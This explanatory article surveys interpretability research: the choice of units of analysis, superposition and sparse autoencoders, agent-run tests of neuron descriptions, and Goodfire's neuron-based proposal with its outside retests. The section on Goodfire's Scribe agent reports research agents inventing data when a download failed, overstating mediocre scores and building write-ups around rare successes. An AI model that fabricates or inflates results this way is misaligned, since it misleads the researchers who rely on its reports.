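# Human-proposed units of analysis and agent-run tests in neural network interpretability

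## What a unit of analysis is and how the work is divided

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, so researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers do. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers do this by dividing the network into parts. The kind of part they choose is the unit of analysis, and there are several competing kinds.

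For years, the people who chose the unit also ran the experiments on it. People still usually propose the unit, but agents (language models that plan, write and run experiments over many steps with tools) now do more and more of the testing.

### The parts of a network

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or codes for pieces of text, and computes an answer through a series of stages called layers. The calculation uses weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one input to the next. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input.

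A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer, and it outputs a single number for each input. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. Under that rule, a neuron with weights of 3 and −4 turns incoming numbers of 2 and 1 into 6 − 4 = 2. Incoming numbers of 1 and 1 give a total of −1, so the output is 0, and researchers say the neuron did not fire.

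Most language models use a design called the transformer. For each word or word fragment in a text, a transformer keeps a running sum of activations called the residual stream. Every layer takes this sum as input and adds its result back. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. In "The shelf fell because it was loose", for example, a head can bring information about "shelf" to the position of "it". Blocks of neurons then process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into probabilities for the next word.

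A list of activations is also a point in a space with one dimension per activation, which is why much of the field's vocabulary is geometric.

### Four candidate units

The neuron is the obvious candidate for a unit of analysis because the network's design already defines it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons that fire on curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to curves at a different angle.

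A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Suppose the running sum held only two numbers and French text pushed it along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The two numbers would represent "French" only in combination, so researchers would measure how much of it is present by multiplying each number by the matching part of the direction and adding the results. Activations of 3 and 4 give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while activations of 4 and −3 give 0.

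Neurons and features describe what happens on a given input, whereas a parameter component is part of the network's weights. The components sum to the full weights, and only a few should be needed on any input. For example, a layer might double its first incoming number and triple its second. Its weights then split into a doubling component and a tripling component. If the input is 5 and 0, deleting the tripling component leaves the output at 10 and 0. In a real network, nobody can find the split by looking at the weights, so researchers train a program to find one.

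Finally, a manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies continuously. The curve detectors are a simple example. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped firing as its neighbor started, and together the family covered all 360 degrees. If the unit is the manifold instead of the neuron, this family is a single closed loop rather than a handful of separate detectors, and each position on the loop corresponds to an angle of the curve in the image.

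An ontology is a claim about which kinds of units make up a network. Olah and colleagues proposed one when they called features the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they labeled the claim speculative.

Researchers get much of their evidence about any kind of unit by interfering with it. Ablation means removing or weakening a unit to see what changes in the output. Steering means adding a unit's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Researchers also study circuits, which are connected sets of units that together carry out a task. In one InceptionV1 circuit, a neuron fires on cars because its weights favor windows at the top and wheels at the bottom of the image patch it covers.

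### Why neurons gave way to features

One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that researchers optimized to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a look that all three share. A unit that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. Connections between polysemantic units are even harder to interpret, because a single link between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

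Olah and colleagues found a possible cause in the layer after the car neuron. There, the network spread the car information over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, with no neuron dedicated to cars. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, which is now the name for the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions holds exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, though only *n* that are exactly so. The overlap does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. In Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that superposition let the networks store more features when each feature was only rarely present. It also caused interference between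 features, which the networks then had to filter out.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that if concepts outnumber neurons, some neurons must represent more than one concept. But neurons can also do this when there are enough of them for each concept to have its own. For example, two concepts could lie along the two diagonals of a two-neuron layer, so that both neurons respond to both concepts. A polysemantic neuron is therefore evidence for superposition, but not proof of it. The interpretability company Goodfire has since argued against the superposition hypothesis.

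Most researchers accepted superposition as a working assumption and looked for the overlapping directions. Older statistical methods could not find them because they never return more directions than the space has dimensions. Researchers can find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first layer turns a list of activations into a much longer list that is almost all zeros, and its second layer rebuilds the original activations from the few nonzero entries. Each entry in the longer list stands for one direction in the dictionary, and each direction is a candidate feature.

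SAEs became the most popular tool of their kind, but their faults are why researchers still consider other units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews these faults in detail. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. SAE features also describe activations but not the weights that produce them, which is the argument for using parameter components. And a dictionary of separate directions doesn't describe how the directions for related concepts, such as January, February and March, are arranged relative to one another, which is the argument for using manifolds.

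### Three questions a test can address

A stress test is an experiment designed so that a proposed unit, or a description of it, could fail. What a pass is worth depends on the question behind the test:

- The description question: is this description of this unit right?
- The generality question: do units of this kind generally behave as claimed?
- The comparison question: is this kind of unit better than a rival kind?

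In OpenAI's early project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and write a short description of what the neuron responds to. A language model then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of a text. Each description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

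More than 1,000 neurons passed on the description question, with descriptions that scored at least 0.8. But neurons did badly on the generality question, because the project covered all 307,200 of the model's neurons and only about a third of one percent passed. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

Even if all 307,200 neurons had passed, the result would not have shown how neurons compare with other units, because nobody would yet have scored any other kind. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in the activations, adjusting each one so that a description could predict it well. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class, report that in layer 10 neurons averaged 0.147 and the optimized directions 0.718. Both kinds of unit were scored by the same measure, but the directions had a large advantage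 because the search had tuned them to it. A direction can also be easy to describe without being a real part of the computation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that even arbitrarily chosen directions often yield plausible explanations when people look at the inputs that activate them most.

The curve detectors are another example of this, without any scores. Even if each detector passed every test of the description "fires on curves at this angle", the loop might still be the better unit, because it would explain why the detectors form a family.

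*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) splits the description question into two claims. The first is that the neuron fires on all and only the text that refers to the concept, and the second is that the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. EleutherAI, an open research group, illustrated the first with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad for this feature, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. For the second, the group described a feature that fires on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern. It clearly makes words such as "she" and "her" more likely in the output, but a test based only on what activates the feature will miss this effect.

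### From hand labeling to agents

In 2020 people both proposed the units and tested them. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that curve detectors detect curves. They optimized images to excite the neurons, and curves appeared. They also collected the photographs that excited the neurons most, drew artificial curves and rotated images. They found a curve-detecting procedure in the weights and checked which later neurons use the detectors. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it largely mimicked the original. They wrote that thousands of hours of studying individual neurons had made them confident that neurons or other directions are usually understandable.

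Work like that does not scale to networks with tens of billions of parameters, so in 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to do the labeling. A fixed procedure picked the example texts, and GPT-4 described what they had in common. In one variant, GPT-4 also proposed counterexamples and used them to revise its description. In July 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

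At MIT, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) let a language model choose the experiments. Real neurons have no known correct labels to check an answer against, so the researchers built *FIND*, a set of more than 2,000 small functions with known rules, some of which imitate neurons. Their automated interpretability agent could feed a function any input and see the output. In one run, the hidden concept was road transport. The agent first tried a few everyday words, and "car" scored 0.98 while "cat" and "tree" scored almost nothing. It then tried other vehicles, getting 0.98 for "bus", 0.95 for "motorcycle", 0.0004 for "boat" and 0.001 for "helicopter". It concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. That label was close but too broad, because "train" had scored only 0.13, and "road" would have fit the results better.

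The best agent, running on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It was weak at choosing which inputs to test. It tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. On the functions that imitate concept neurons, it succeeded 56% of the time when it started without example words. GPT-4 reached 89% without any experiments when it was given ten example words, two of them relevant, from a list that people had drawn up. Adding experiments didn't improve that result, but on factual relations such as country to capital, examples and experiments together reached 92%, against 78% for experiments alone and 74% for examples alone. In Gordon (2024), *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Rott Shaham similarly said that the agents missed finer details, probably because they sampled too little where a function behaved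 irregularly. The models are now several generations old, and the numbers are of historical interest.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MIT's next agent, MAIA, which worked on real vision networks. MAIA could fetch the 15 images that most activate a neuron, generate new images from text and edit existing ones. For example, to test whether the response of a neuron that fires on bow ties depends on who wears them, it could generate images of a pet and a child, each wearing a bow tie. To guard against confirmation bias, it could also ask a fresh copy of its own model, with no memory of the earlier experiments, to describe an image.

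The researchers drew 100 neurons at random from each of three networks and had human experts label a quarter of them with the same tools MAIA used. To score a label, they measured how strongly the neuron fired on new images that should excite it if the label was right. MAIA beat an older one-pass labeling method on all three networks and often matched the experts. It still needed people to steer it away from confirmation bias and conclusions based on a few samples.

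Later agents had more freedom in how they experimented. MAIA had to fit each experiment into a single function. Its successor in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) writes free-form code and can reuse results from earlier experiments. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a MAIA agent gets up to 25 rounds to label "one visual concept/neuron". It is instructed to prefer small experiments and update its hypotheses after each one. The same loop accepts either an SAE feature or a neuron because someone has chosen between them before the agent starts.

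More automation of this kind would not remove that dependence. Sharkey and colleagues judged in early 2025 that fully automating existing methods would still not explain model behavior satisfactorily. They thought the way networks are divided was perhaps the most important flaw in the search for circuits. Atkinson and Feucht had drawn much the same lesson from the GPT-4 and MAIA papers, writing that the hard parts are conceptual and that nobody knows which units to interpret.

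### The tasks in one research cycle

"The AI did the research" can mean many things, so it helps to break a cycle of research into tasks and record who did each.

| Task | Curve detectors, 2020 (Olah and colleagues) | GPT-2 labels, 2023 (Bills and colleagues) | MAIA, 2024 (Rott Shaham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the unit | People | People | People |
| Set the criterion for a pass | People | People | People |
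| Design the test | People | People, one procedure for every neuron | Agent, with tools from people |
| Run it | People | Software and language models | Agent |
| Read the result | People | GPT-4 writes the label, a formula scores it | Agent |
| Revise the unit | People | Search program, toward a goal people set | Nobody |

The last row is easy to overlook. When a test fails, the description may be wrong, or the unit may be a bad one that no description will fit. Rott Shaham and colleagues made some of their artificial test neurons polysemantic, with rules such as "trains or instruments". MAIA only had to name both concepts to be correct, whereas Olah and colleagues treated such neurons as a reason to look for a different unit.

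## Neurons: Goodfire's proposal and its agent-run tests

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which proposed returning to the neuron as the unit of analysis. Much of the evidence he was rejecting came from his own work. He and Chris Olah had found the car circuit with which *Zoom In* introduced superposition, and he had started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 labeled GPT-2's neurons. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

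Cammarata disagrees with how researchers interpreted polysemantic neurons. He thinks the concepts that share a neuron are nearly always related. Under the superposition hypothesis, as he describes it, a network that runs out of neurons stops grouping related concepts and starts combining unrelated ones, only because they don't interfere. Many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so a researcher learns almost nothing from knowing which concepts share a neuron, and first needs an SAE or something similar to separate them. If Cammarata is right, researchers can skip that step and study neurons and their connections directly.

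### Rereading the car-and-cat neuron

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a shape, a sharp V that opens outward. According to *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), an account of the essay by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, fox faces and rising jets of flame or water also excite the neuron, while soft, rounded shapes suppress it.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese site Leiphone, attributes the old mistake to how researchers generated their images. The algorithm that optimized an image to excite a neuron took any shortcut that made the neuron fire more strongly. Because InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in the images, and people who saw whiskers concluded that the neuron was partly about animals. Cammarata's team constrained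 the algorithm to follow how real photographs activate the network. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation, and found balls, round faces and round wheels.

Those suppressing images matter because anyone can find something that cats and cars have in common after the fact. A V shape is a more credible explanation because it also covers things that are neither cats nor cars, such as the spray from a fireboat, and explains what suppresses the neuron. It is less obvious how it covers the cat legs that Olah and colleagues also listed in 2020.

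The other half of the old case was the car circuit, which spreads information about cars over dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had assumed that later neurons could recover "car" from the combination, but Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination". According to 高, his team used agent tools to cut connections and see what changed, and to trace gradients through the circuit, which show how a small change in one neuron would alter others. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. The fronts of cars and the faces of dogs both fit this description, and later layers send them down separate paths. Dogs filled the optimized images because the training set has far more dogs than cars.

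This was the only circuit of its kind in the 2020 paper, and the only one Cammarata ever saw. He knows of no other published example. One circuit is weak evidence for an assumption that shaped years of research, though losing the best-known example does not refute the hypothesis. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data did use superposition, but it is unclear how much large networks use it.

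### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata blames the mess in InceptionV1's late layers on the architecture rather than superposition. He says the architecture made those layers overflow, and weak tools made the result look worse than it was. Designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn, such as residual connections, which let a layer add to a running sum instead of replacing it. Cammarata trained a version with improvements like these, keeping the model's size and training data the same. In its last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. DeepTech深科技 identifies the modern design as ConvNeXt, a later type of image network.

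He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones a single neuron covers many kinds of car, while the large ones have separate neurons for specific cars. Reducing the size made the concepts coarser but didn't mix cars with unrelated things.

In a harsher experiment, the team cut layer 3b, an early layer that contains curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. As Cammarata understands superposition, all ten neurons should have been jumbled, but according to 高, all ten were clear. One neuron for curves and rings had replaced ten curve detectors at different angles, and two more neurons detected circles.

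This evidence is weaker than it looks. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition helped when each feature was rarely present. Nearly every photograph contains curves, so even a believer in superposition should expect little of it in a layer that detects them. Squeezing a late layer that detects many rare objects would be a better test, and the 300-fold series comes closer to that.

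### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes that some neurons respond to odd collections of things because of recursive generalization. During training, a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones, then further responses from those, like the branches of a tree. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. The idea comes from a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote and that he says everyone forgot.

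In a longer chain, a neuron might start out detecting yellow rapeseed flowers, then respond to other yellow things because of their color and to round things because of their shape, then to a dog that happens to be standing in the flower field, and eventually to broccoli.

A chain of a few steps can connect almost any two things, so researchers who look only at a finished neuron's responses can always tell a story about how it grew. To test the hypothesis, they can save copies of the network during training and check whether each new response starts close to an existing one, as the hypothesis predicts. Under superposition, a new response could start anywhere. Cammarata has followed neurons this way, including the least legible ones he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1. He reports that new responses start close to existing ones everywhere he has looked.

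If that is right, researchers can use the list of things that share a neuron to study how the network came to group them. But the list is no shorter, so a description of a neuron that fires on "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" still has to mention all three.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The essay's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata's team counted poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be either positive or negative has two. The team estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

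In 2023, by contrast, the OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. As DeepTech深科技 points out, comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress, because the models, the tools and the standard for a pass all changed. Counting poles also changes the result. A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would once have counted as one polysemantic neuron, but in the audit it counts as two clean poles.

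In a long note on the 90%, Cammarata says the figure depends most on how far into the weak activations one looks. One neuron fires strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to him. Another fires on the *Titanic*, and more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Whether each of these neurons has one job is a matter of taste, as is whether to group closely related idioms in two languages.

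The tools can also wrongly report that a neuron has unrelated functions. When one tool reported this about the *Titanic* neuron, the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but he says these samples were small. He would have preferred not to publish a single score, but he put it back because early reviewers felt lost without one.

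An estimate like this can motivate a research program, but it can't prove much, because the same people set the threshold and judged what counts as one job. The technical paper that followed used measures that depend less on judgment.

### How a neuron in a current model works

The neurons in that paper are more complicated than the kind that replaces a negative total with zero. They use a design called SwiGLU, which Yeh (2026), in *SwiGLU*, describes as standard in many frontier language models. A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of incoming weights, so it calculates two totals from the same inputs. One total is the gate, *g*, and the other is called up, *u*. The activation is

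*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*)).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. If *g* is 4, SiLU(*g*) is about 3.93. The gate is open, so a *u* of 2 gives an activation of 7.86 and a *u* of −2 gives −7.86. If *g* is −4, SiLU(*g*) is about −0.07. The gate is almost closed, so the same two values of *u* give −0.14 and 0.14.

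The gate mostly determines whether the neuron fires strongly, and *u* determines the sign of its activation. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron then multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream. A negative activation adds the same list with every sign reversed. One neuron can therefore push the model in two opposite directions, so it makes sense to look at its positive and negative poles separately.

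*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds "John" through the reversed list. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the texts it fires on, but its contribution to the output is the same in both cases. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

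### Three ways the proposal could have failed

The technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and sends each word or word fragment to only a few of them.

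The paper names three results that would have counted against neurons as units of analysis. Individual neurons might rarely play identifiable roles, so that the meaningful units would be clusters of neurons, or directions or manifolds in activation space. Each neuron might take extreme values on inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or it might be impossible to describe neurons precisely enough to predict when and how strongly they fire. Naming these results in advance makes the work a stress test, and each has its own experiment.

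**Removing weak activations.** Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on every pass through the model. The loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.00, for example, it would rise to about 2.06, and the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next word would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which the paper locates above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd.

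inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, who later retested the claim on 23 models, spell out what the rule removed. In each layer, and for each word or fragment, it kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. It left alone a further expert that is always switched on. With that one included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

Damage to something the model does rarely can also have little effect on the average loss. One part of the paper covers restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably the small positive ones produced when *g* and *u* are both below zero. If reasoning needed restoring, removing activations by strength alone did more damage than the 2.9% figure reflects.

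A larger problem is that the experiment doesn't show that each strong firing means something by itself, so it doesn't rule out the failure it was meant to. It shows only that a few hundred strong firings per layer account for most of the layer's effect. A larger unit may still explain those firings better, as with InceptionV1's curve detectors.

**Counting modes.** The second experiment examines what a neuron's strong activations are used for. Tigges and colleagues argue that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on what one accepts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may serve the same computation. So they first ask what the neuron does, and then whether the texts that activate it look alike. They trace which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output, which gives a small circuit around the neuron. They then group similar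 circuits into clusters they call modes.

Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that was far more important than the rest. Neurons with multiple modes had only a few. For example, one neuron's main mode is about Colorado, and its rare second mode is about tornadoes. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic, but claims that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions.

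Weighing modes by importance is reasonable for explaining ordinary behavior but poorly suited to finding rare behavior, because a neuron that is almost always about Colorado passes the test no matter what else it occasionally does. The number of modes also depends on how different two circuits must be to count as separate, which is a more measurable form of Cammarata's problem of what counts as "one thing".

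This experiment includes the random-direction baselines. A researcher can pick an arbitrary direction in the activations, one that the network's design does not single out, and analyze it the same way as a neuron. If random directions also had one dominant mode most of the time, the result would reflect the method or the texts rather than anything special about neurons. This is a serious possibility, since Sharkey and colleagues had warned that arbitrary directions often yield plausible explanations. The comparison question therefore depends on the size of the gap between neurons and random directions, which the paper's headline percentages don't measure because they are all scores for neurons alone.

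### How the agents write and test descriptions

Agents wrote the neuron descriptions that the third experiment needs. In DeepTech深科技's account, an agent looks at the data on when a neuron fired and proposes a function for it. The agent then checks the neuron's connections to earlier and later neurons and designs new experiments. If the hypothesis doesn't account for every firing, the agent can look for counterexamples, which help the researchers correct the hypothesis. Cammarata's team also had agents examine up to 100,000 attribution graphs, which map how much each part of the network contributed to an output. Explaining a neuron this way gives clues about the neurons it connects to.

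A second agent then receives only the finished description, without the neuron's weights or activations, and writes new texts that should activate the neuron. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents also wrote near misses, which are texts close in meaning that should not activate the neuron. Among the descriptions the team could properly evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses.

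This may be the project's most informative number, because the near misses reveal vague descriptions. If an agent described the Colorado neuron as "American states", a text about Utah would show that the description was too broad. The result still leaves much unexplained, since about one in four texts that should have worked did not.

Tigges and colleagues report three further measures, and each has its own blind spot.

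In the detection test, a judge model reads a neuron's description and a passage, and predicts whether the neuron will fire. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random text. But random text is easy to rule out. The description "American states" would do well on this test, because most random passages have nothing to do with any state. This accuracy also means less in ordinary use, where strong firings are rare. If a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, then in 100,000 passages it would catch 95 of the 100 real firings and raise 4,995 false alarms.

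In the simulation test, a model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation word by word. The researchers ablate the real neuron, which damages the predictions of the model being studied, then substitute the simulated activations and measure how much of the damage this repairs. In the high-activation range, the simulation recovered 73% of what could be restored. This test improves on OpenAI's 2023 correlation score because it measures whether the description captures what matters for the studied model's output.

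The 73% is measured against the maximum recoverable loss, which can be smaller than the total increase caused by ablation. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be recovered, the simulation would recover 0.0058, or 58% of the total increase. The score also leaves out weak activations. Readers can't infer from a good score for one simulated neuron what would happen if simulations replaced thousands of neurons at once and their errors accumulated.

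In one test, a model used the descriptions to write new texts, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion words and word fragments. A description that only summarized the known examples would be unlikely to produce such texts. But a description can pass by capturing just one of the things a neuron responds to. For a neuron that responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, a description that missed the tornadoes could still pass with the highest score on record. The InceptionV1 pictures with whiskers in them were also built to excite a neuron as strongly as possible, and they misled people about what the neuron does.

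All of these results depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

### Scribe and the optimism of agents

What Goodfire had already learned about research agents helps explain the blind second agent. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes Scribe, the company's experimenter agent. An experimenter agent has to produce a valid conclusion, and no test suite can check that the way one can check the software most coding agents build.

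Scribe works in a notebook, a document that holds code, results and notes together and keeps a model loaded between steps. Goodfire calls the use of a notebook the biggest single lesson of its work with research agents, because an agent can fix a trivial mistake in one cell without starting again. In an early trial, researchers gave Scribe a genomics model called Evo 2, an SAE for it and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features. One of the features it found fires on the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in their paper on Evo 2. In another task, Scribe looked for the sets of neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi.

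Goodfire found its agents biased toward optimism. An agent that couldn't download a dataset might invent data showing the trend it expected. Agents described a mediocre score as "meaningful signal", or built a write-up around the one input in a hundred that worked. They also mistook bugs for major findings and accepted a score of 100% without question. Goodfire responded by adding critic agents that review an experiment afterwards or interrupt it while it runs. In one case, GPT-5 caught an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are now several generations old, and Goodfire expected many of the faults to become less common as models improved.

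An agent with these habits is a bad judge of its own neuron descriptions. The blind test measures whether the neuron fires on new text, so it doesn't rely on the agent's judgment, and favorable wording in the write-up can't change the result. Goodfire says that human checking is the main bottleneck when agents run many experiments. Neuron descriptions suit agents so well in large part because most of this checking can be done without a human.

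No comparable number exists for whether the neuron is the right unit in the first place.

### Who did what

| Task | Rereading InceptionV1 (Cammarata) | Neurons in Qwen3.6 (Tigges and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the unit | People | People |
| Set the criterion for a pass | People | People |
| Design the test | People | People chose the measures, agents designed experiments on single neurons |
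| Run it | People, with agent tools for the car circuit | Software and agents |
| Read the result | People | Models scored the descriptions, people interpreted the totals |
| Revise the unit | People, who began counting poles | People, who moved from concepts to modes |

The agents revised descriptions, but people made every change to the unit itself. This history doesn't establish that agents can't yet make that kind of change. The evidence about neuron 4e:55 had been public since March 2020, and human researchers, including the two who found the car circuit, misread it for six years. Cammarata read it correctly after many months of studying neurons, with better tools for making images and some help from agents on the circuit. Because the discovery took people this long, we can infer little from it about what an agent would have found if someone had asked it the same question.

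Researchers who set agents to work on neurons asked them a different question. MAIA's standard only required an agent to name both meanings of a test neuron, so an agent could have answered "cat faces or car fronts" for 4e:55 and received full credit. It would have had no reason to check whether the two were one shape. Testing whether an agent can do what Cammarata did would require giving it the network and the 2020 paper and asking whether the paper is right.

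## Neurons: what other researchers found when they retested them

On November 10, 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire published a count of how few neurons a model needs, based on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. By the end of the month, two outside groups had tested neurons in other models. A group writing as inneratom-ai counted the neurons a model needs for each word. Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined what each neuron adds to the output. Both groups found reasons to study neurons, but the counts also suggest that large models could stay hard to understand even if every neuron in them were easy to interpret.

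### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues kept a set number of neurons and measured how much the loss rose. inneratom-ai instead fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model had to keep on each token (a word or word fragment) to stay within it. They tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning they run every token through all their neurons.

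In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% and the largest 21.5%. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, an earlier study of seven smaller language models, also found that representations become sparser with size on average, though with several different patterns of change.

But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The share of its neurons that it needs per token is a little more than half as large, so it needs about 20 times as many neurons per token.

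| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every model family, the count grew more slowly than model size. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

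The share and the number support opposite conclusions because they describe different things. The share describes how often an average neuron is needed. If a model needs 21.5% of its neurons on an average token, then an average neuron is needed on 21.5% of tokens. The share is smaller in larger models, so their neurons are more selective, which helps anyone who wants to describe them one at a time. This also fits Cammarata's observation that only the larger versions of image networks had separate neurons for specific kinds of car.

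Explaining why a model chose a particular word requires accounting for the neurons that mattered to that choice, and in the largest Gemma 3 model there are about 286,000 of them. The title of inneratom-ai's post, *LLMs are not already clean*, refers to this difficulty.

Neither measure tests Cammarata's main claim that about 90% of poles have one main job. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a single word, and each could still have one clear job. inneratom-ai say they will test the 90% figure next in a labeling study.

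The counts also depend on choices in the method. The 2.9% limit is arbitrary, since it is how much the loss rose when Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer. Because the limit is a percentage, it is stricter for better models. A loss of 3.0 is allowed to rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2.0 by only 0.058. Larger models usually have lower losses, so this may explain some of the twentyfold increase in the count, though probably not most of it. The rule for ranking neurons also affects the count. Goodfire's rule keeps the same number of neurons in every layer, about 18% of its model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed only 12% for the same rise in loss.

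### How the choice of texts affects the result

A mixture-of-experts model has a router, which decides which experts process each token. A neuron is selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. If a router sent one expert mostly legal text, for example, every neuron in that expert would seem to be about law.

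To check how much of the effect came from sorting, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar data points. In the two models they checked, the neurons looked almost as selective as when the router sorted the tokens, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the text. They haven't run this check on the model Goodfire tested, and they warn that the result may differ there because that model's router depends much less on what the token is.

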